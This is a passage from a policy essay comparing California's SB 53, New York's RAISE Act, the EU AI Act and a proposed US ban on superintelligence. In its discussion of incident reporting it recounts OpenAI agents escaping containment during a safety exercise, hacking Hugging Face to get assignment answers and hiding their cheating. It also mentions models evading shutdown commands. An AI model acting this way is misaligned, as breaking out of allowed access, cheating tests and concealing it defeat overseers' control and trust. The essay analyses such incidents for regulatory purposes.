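The signatories included Nate Soares, who runs the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, and several leaders of PauseAI, which campaigns for a halt. Guillaume Verdon, founder of the accelerationist movement that wants AI built as fast as possible, also signed. So did Gary Marcus, who doubts that language models will lead to superintelligence, and the three people who wrote *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy*. Dan Hendrycks, the centre's director, said that people in the coalition "disagree on almost everything" (quoted in Constantin 2026, *'Not a safe AI company'*).

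The wording helps explain how they could all sign. The statement attributes the warning about self-improving AI to Anthropic, so a signatory doesn't have to believe it. Marcus can accuse the company of not acting on its own warnings even if he thinks self-improving AI is a long way off. To this extent, the statement is an incompletely theorised agreement, and a reasonable one.

The complaint about "self-serving regulation" is different because its supporters have nearly opposite concerns. When the centre announced the statement, it accused Anthropic of lobbying to weaken AI safety bills. *The Accelerationists Are Trying to Stop Anthropic* (Dellinger, 2026) reports that Verdon fears the company will use regulation to lock its rivals into safety requirements. If Anthropic lost influence, some signatories would hope for stricter laws and a slower race, while Verdon would hope for fewer rules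 and more competition. They can't all get what they expect, so their unanimity on this point is close to what Mongin described.

Dellinger also thought the statement was vague enough for almost anyone to sign, though some people still found it too strong. Nathan Lambert, an advocate of open models, agreed that Anthropic was seeking power but declined to sign. Hendrycks said that many safety groups privately agreed but feared for their funding or their relationship with the company. The signatories therefore include people who want opposite laws, and some who support the statement are not among them.

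An earlier statement from the same centre shows how little such wording can commit people to. In 2023, Amodei and Sam Altman of OpenAI signed its one-sentence declaration that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. Three years later, the centre was accusing Amodei's company of recklessness. The declaration did not specify what an AI company should or should not do, so each side could claim to be keeping to it.

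The joint text had far fewer authors, but a legislator could turn several of its proposals into a bill. The November statement contains no such proposals, and a bill would quickly divide its signatories. For example, PauseAI might consider compulsory audits far too weak, while Verdon might see them as the kind of requirement he had signed the statement to prevent.

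## How have legislatures dealt with the disagreement?

People who want opposite laws can sign the same statement, but a bill has to specify which companies it covers and what they must do. California, New York and the European Union have passed laws on frontier AI that legislators could support without agreeing on what the technology will be able to do. In Congress, by contrast, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar have proposed the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which would forbid AI with certain capabilities.

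| | What it assumes about capability | What brings its duties into force | Cost if the feared capability never arrives | How it can change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53 (California, since January 2026) | Frontier models might become able to cause a catastrophe | More than 10²⁶ operations in training, with extra duties above $500 million in yearly revenue | Safety documents, risk assessments and incident reports | A state department recommends new definitions each year, and the legislature decides |
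| RAISE Act (New York, from January 2027) | The same | The same | The same, plus registration and a share of the regulator's running costs | The regulator can add reporting duties itself |
| EU AI Act, rules for models with systemic risk | The most capable models carry systemic risk unless the developer shows otherwise | Placing a model on the EU market after training it with more than 10²⁵ operations, or designation by the European Commission | Testing, risk reduction, security and incident reports | The Commission can change the threshold |
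| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act (proposed) | Superintelligence is possible, and near enough to ban now | A system's having a banned capability, though the pause on advanced AI applies regardless | Delay to advanced AI, and the loss of any useful system the definition covers | Congress would have to amend the ban, while a new regulator's rules would end the pause |

### California lets companies choose the thresholds

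Governor Newsom signed SB 53 in September 2025, a year after he vetoed SB 1047. The findings in the California Legislature's *SB 53* (2025) record a "concern" that advanced AI "could have capabilities that pose catastrophic risks". A sceptic can accept that people have this concern without sharing it.

The law defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion of damage, in a single incident. The model has to do this by giving expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, by carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime with no meaningful human oversight, or by escaping the control of its developer or user.

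Every developer that trains a model above the compute threshold must publish basic facts about it on release, such as its intended uses, and report critical safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days. These developers must not mislead people about catastrophic risk or punish safety staff who report a serious danger. Developers with more than $500 million in yearly revenue must also publish and follow a safety framework, summarise their risk assessments when they release a model, and regularly send the state a summary of the risks from models they use internally. The state can fine only these larger developers, by up to $1 million per violation.

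The framework has to describe the thresholds the developer uses to decide whether a model has dangerous capabilities, and the safeguards that follow if it does. This is an if-then commitment in which the company chooses both the thresholds and the safeguards, so legislators didn't have to agree on which capabilities matter or how to test for them. A company that doubts the danger can set a higher threshold than a company that is worried about it and still comply.

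The state can fine a large developer for violating its own published framework, which gives the developer a reason to promise little. The developer can also rewrite the framework, as Anthropic repeatedly did with its voluntary policy in 2026. But it must publish any important change within 30 days and justify it, so quietly raising a threshold because its newest model had reached it would be illegal.

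The compute count includes later training as well as the first stage, which settles one of the questions Ball and Ramakrishnan raised about such thresholds. The text doesn't mention crashed runs or the computing used to generate artificial training data. From January 2027, California's Department of Technology must recommend each year whether to update the definitions of a frontier model and a frontier developer. It must consider whether a company could tell before training that the law would apply, and whether outsiders could check. The review only addresses whom the law covers, so the legislature will have to find out some other way if the safeguards are too weak.

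### New York copied most of California's law

The RAISE Act that New York's legislature passed in June 2025 was stricter. The law professor Peter Salib writes in the Lawfare article *For AI Safety Regulation, a Bird in the Hand Is Worth Many* (2025) that developers that spent at least $100 million on training would have had to publish a safety plan and put "appropriate" safeguards in place against unreasonable risks of disaster. The state could have sought between $10 million and $30 million from a developer that failed to comply.

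Governor Kathy Hochul signed the bill that December only after legislators agreed to change it. According to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026), she objected in her memorandum that the draft imposed broad obligations "without adequate specificity". She signed the amendments in March 2026. MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* (2026) explains that the amendments replaced much of the text with California's and dropped the $100 million threshold.

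The amended text, the New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), no longer contains the general duty to have appropriate safeguards. The maximum fine is now $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. But developers have only 72 hours to report critical safety incidents, compared with 15 days in California.

New York also bars large frontier developers from developing, deploying or operating a frontier model in the state unless they register by filing a disclosure statement and pay their share of the regulator's costs. They must pay even if they think frontier AI is harmless. The requirement resembles licensing, but the statement mainly identifies the company, its owners and its contacts, and the law sets no safety test for registration.

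The regulator, an office within the Department of Financial Services, can adopt further reporting and publication requirements without returning to the legislature. Governor Hochul has suggested that the state could go further and require an AI "kill switch" (Spangler, 2026, *NYS' new AI oversight office gets first full-time hire, Gov. Hochul announces*). That requirement would restrict how companies build and run their models, so it would probably need a new law.

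New York has spent the autumn preparing to enforce the RAISE Act. The office made its first full-time hire in September and opened its registration website on 10 November. A week later the attorney general announced a team to enforce the law, according to EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (2026). The duties begin on 1 January 2027, so there is no record of compliance yet. Illinois will follow with its own law, SB 315, in 2027, according to Chip Dispatch's *New York Opens AI Safety Registration Portal* (2026).

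### Does disclosure achieve enough?

Stanford Law School's *California's Disclosure Gambit* criticises SB 53 for requiring companies to describe their precautions but not to prove that they work. The law doesn't define an adequate risk assessment, prescribe any tests or stop a company from releasing a model that fails the company's own tests. The essay concludes that such a law "would not have prevented Chernobyl", though it would have given the appearance of oversight. It points out that financial disclosure didn't prevent the 2008 crash and that nutrition labels haven't ended obesity.

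These comparisons set a high bar, since a law can be useful without ending obesity. The essay also overstates the alternative when it says SB 1047 defined safety tests. The bill would have banned the release of models that posed an "unreasonable" risk and left developers and courts to work out what that meant. But the essay raises the right question, because even a cheap law may waste money if it does almost nothing.

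The break-even chance of a dangerous capability arriving depends on how much harm a disclosure law prevents. In the earlier invented example, the capability carried a 5% chance of a $100 billion loss, or $5 billion of expected harm. Suppose the law costs $2 million whether or not the capability arrives. If disclosure prevents 1% of the expected harm, or $50 million, the law is worth having when the capability has more than a 4% chance of arriving. If disclosure prevents only 0.1%, or $5 million, the chance must be more than 40%. A capability sceptic can therefore oppose even a very cheap law if she also thinks companies will ignore what it makes them disclose.

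Disclosure might do more good by giving legislators evidence for later decisions, as Casper and colleagues hoped, but much of this evidence will be secret. Bot Mutiny's *New York's AI Safety Law Makes the Biggest AI Companies Report Disasters* (2026) stresses that New York's incident reports are exempt from public records law. California's are also exempt. California will publish anonymised summaries from January 2027 and New York from January 2028. Officials in both states may share the full reports with other parts of government, so sceptical legislators might see details that sceptical voters won't.

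In the summer of 2026, more than a thousand OpenAI agents escaped containment during a safety exercise and hacked the AI company Hugging Face to find answers for their assignment, according to Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026). They also tried to hide their cheating. Most people would call this a safety incident, but it isn't obvious that SB 53 defines incidents in a way that required OpenAI to report it.

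The law lists four kinds of critical safety incident. Three require injury, death or harm from a catastrophic risk that has materialised. The fourth applies when a model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke that behaviour, in a way that shows "materially increased catastrophic risk". The agents' attempts at concealment might qualify. But a company that thinks its agents were cheating on a test and would never have hurt anyone could conclude that the catastrophic risk had not increased. The drafters chose whom to cover without settling the disagreement about risk, so companies still have to judge that risk themselves when they decide what to report.

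### Europe presumes that the largest models carry risk

The EU AI Act goes further than the American state laws because it requires developers to reduce risks as well as describe them. Its stricter rules for general-purpose models apply to models with "systemic risk", which the Act ties to high-impact capabilities. Article 3, as adopted in 2024, defines high-impact capabilities as those that match or exceed the capabilities recorded in the most advanced models. The definition is relative, so some models would qualify even if AI stopped improving.

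Under Article 51, the law presumes that a model has these capabilities if its training used more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of the American states' threshold. The developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of the model meeting this condition, or of learning that it will. The developer can then argue that the model's particular characteristics make it an exception that poses no systemic risk. If the Commission is not convinced, the duties apply. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold as posing systemic risk.

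This gives a sceptical developer a way out that SB 53 doesn't, much like the exemption in an early draft of SB 1047. But it puts the burden of proof on the developer, so a developer who says there is no danger will lose to an official who says it is unknown whenever the evidence is inconclusive.

Article 55 requires developers of these models to test them, including by simulated attack, to assess and reduce systemic risks, to report serious incidents and to keep the models secure. Many follow a voluntary code of practice to show that they comply. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) explains that a company following the code must assign people to oversee risks, own them, monitor them and check that the others are doing their jobs, and must give these people enough money, information and computing power. The company has to pay for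 all this even if its models prove harmless, which makes the fixed cost higher than under SB 53.

The Commission can change the compute threshold without a new act of the European Parliament, which is an advantage if computing gets cheaper or smaller models become more dangerous. But developers can't be sure that a model outside the rules today will still be outside them next year.

The duties began in August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them until 2 August 2026. It can now restrict a model's availability and fine its developer up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). A company with €20 billion in turnover would risk a fine of up to €600 million in the EU, compared with $1 million per violation in California.

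The EU's AI Office, the part of the Commission that enforces these rules, sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August. More than 30 companies received one, according to Zhang Ying (2026) in the Chinese journal *Internet Law Review*. *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* (Mätzler) describes the "Simple request for information" as less simple than its title suggested. On 11 September a Commission spokesman said that in extreme cases the Commission could "restrict, withdraw or even recall" models. *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* (Cornelißen, 2026) calls this the harshest measure in the Act.

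The Commission has also asked OpenAI and Anthropic about incidents in which their models got into other organisations' computers. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Sends Information Requests to OpenAI and Anthropic* (2026), citing Euronews, reports that the AI Office had found that the documents the companies volunteered were insufficient. This is some evidence that a legal power to demand information adds to what companies disclose by choice.

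Legal experts disagree about whether the Act covers these incidents. Its definition of a general-purpose model excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before they go on the market. Zhang argues that this creates a loophole for OpenAI's agents, because the company was testing a model it had not released. Stan says the Commission can evaluate models before release, but if Zhang is right, a developer could reply that it has no duties yet. The drafters seem to have assumed that a model becomes dangerous when customers get it, which is doubtful if an AI agent can break out of a test.

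California's law covers incidents involving unreleased models but defines a critical safety incident narrowly. The EU's definition of a serious incident is broader and includes serious harm to property, but it may not apply until a model is released. A break-in during testing that injures nobody could therefore fall outside both laws, even though a cautious legislator would want to know about such an early warning.

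### Should the states have waited for Congress?

American technology companies would mostly prefer one national law to fifty state laws, and some members of Congress want federal law to pre-empt, or override, state laws. In June 2025, a federal budget bill contained a ten-year ban on state AI laws. The legal scholar Kevin Frazier had just criticised the RAISE Act in Lawfare, where Dean Ball and the law professor Alan Rozenshtein had called for federal pre-emption the year before. All three accepted that some targeted regulation of catastrophic risks was necessary.

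Salib summarises Frazier's case as four objections. The fines might be too small for large companies and too large for small ones. The attorney general would have few resources and might use them badly. Words such as "unreasonable" were ambiguous. There might not be enough independent auditors. Ball and Rozenshtein had raised similar doubts about SB 1047. They also worried that one state's view of the right balance between risk and innovation might not represent the country's.

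Salib is sceptical about AI regulation in general, but he thought these objections would count against almost any law, because every law contains vague terms and every regulator has a limited budget. He argued that critics who reject a decent state bill should be able to describe a better one and give some reason to expect Congress to pass it, and he saw little sign of either. He expected a typical AI bill to be much worse than RAISE, which let companies choose their own safeguards and barred private lawsuits.

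He also thought fears of a patchwork of state laws were premature, because the first state law on catastrophic risk had no others to conflict with and later states could copy it. If they passed bad or incompatible laws, Congress could still override them, but states can't repeal a federal ban on state laws. Allowing the state law therefore keeps more options open for someone unsure whether the danger is real.

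Ball and Rozenshtein's point about representation is harder to answer. A developer is unlikely to build a separate model for New York, so a strict law there could affect users in Texas who had no vote on it. This matters much less when a law requires developers to publish documents, as the final RAISE Act mostly does, than when it bans them from releasing a model.

New York adopted California's definitions almost word for word, which supports Salib's point about copying. But the Act became easier to reconcile with California's law by dropping the duty to take appropriate safeguards, which was half of what Salib had defended. New York did address one of Frazier's worries by making developers pay for the regulator. Salib was also right that Congress would not act soon, but he didn't foresee that the Trump administration, which had dismissed AI safety, would temporarily block two frontier models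 in June 2026.

The Senate removed the ten-year ban from the budget bill by 99 votes to 1 in July 2025. That December, President Trump signed an executive order directing the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court. The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC) argues that neither a president nor an agency can erase a state law, and has opposed every attempt at pre-emption since, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI Laws* (2026). The congressional draft that would have frozen state laws for three years met immediate resistance in June 2026. The senators' draft, which would also override state laws, was still under negotiation that autumn. As of December 2026, the state laws remain in place.

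State officials in California and New York may let companies follow a federal rule on reporting incidents instead of the state's own, if the federal rule is at least as strict. New York would still ask for a copy of each report. Companies would avoid duplicate paperwork, and both states could still act on what they learn.

### Banning a capability that people can't agree on

Sanders and Casar announced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act on 3 September 2026. The bill would permanently ban superintelligent AI, pause the development of advanced AI until a federal regulator had written safety rules, and direct the government to seek international agreements, according to *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, from Senator Bernie Sanders' office. It has not become law.

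The sponsors argue largely from what has already happened. Common Dreams quotes Sanders as saying that AI companies admit they don't fully understand the technology and that it is escaping their control, so it would be irresponsible to let them make it more advanced. Casar added that frontier AI is less regulated than a food truck. On this view, the summer's break-ins were warnings, and a government that waits for a worse break-in may act too late.

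*The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, Sanders and Casar's summary of the bill, defines superintelligence in two ways. A system qualifies if its capabilities "match or exceed human cognitive performance" across a broad range of domains or tasks, or if someone could easily modify it to reach that level. It also qualifies if it could plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity, including by undermining the American government. The bill also lists precursor traits, so that the ban would apply before a system became superintelligent. According to Common Dreams, the bill's prohibitions include the ability to subvert shutdown commands.

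The libertarian magazine Reason objected in November in an article titled *Bernie Sanders' "Superintelligence" Ban Would Criminalize Today's AI*. The first definition makes this plausible, because it only requires a system to match human performance, while most people use "superintelligence" for something far beyond human ability. Current models can finish week-long programming tasks, prove new theorems, translate, summarise and answer medical questions, which could well count as a broad range of tasks.

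Someone could also argue that no current system qualifies, because none of the six models that Epoch AI tried on its own office work met the standard it sets for employees. The definition doesn't specify whether "human" means an average adult or a leading expert, how many tasks make a broad range, or how reliably the system must perform them. Two people who have seen the same test results could therefore disagree about whether a company is breaking the law, and their answers would probably depend on their general opinion of AI.

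The sponsors might reply that the bill should cover some existing models. Casar has said that today's models are already too powerful to control properly, and agents have already attacked Hugging Face. This position is coherent, but it makes the bill a restriction on present-day AI, which is much more burdensome than a ban on something nobody has built. It also loses the support of sceptics who would outlaw superintelligence because they think it impossible, but who would be affected by a ban that covered software already in use, such as the program their hospital uses to read scans.

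The Forecasting Research Institute's definition of AGI is more precise, since it specifies whom to compare the system with and excludes systems that succeed only at very high cost. A legislator would still need to name the tests, the required success rate and the official who decides whether a system qualifies. But people who fear that such a system would resist being switched off might consider a ban too late if it applied only after the system had been shown to pass the tests.

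That is why the ban lists precursors, but listing them recreates the problem at an earlier stage. A model that evades a shutdown command in a contrived experiment has shown that it can do so, at least in that setting. A worried official would see a banned trait, while a sceptic would see a program following a badly written instruction. The three laws already passed avoid this dispute by using compute and revenue to decide whom they cover, though they also cover some harmless models. That mistake is tolerable because a developer covered unnecessarily has to write reports or run tests, whereas under the ban the same mistake would make a useful product illegal.

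According to Reason, Casar now considers a narrower ban on recursive self-improvement, meaning AI that builds better AI, a priority for the next Congress. This ban would avoid comparing machines with people, but it would have to distinguish AI that helps researchers from AI that improves itself. METR estimates that AI already speeds up Anthropic's research, so legislators would have to specify how much of the work a person must still do.
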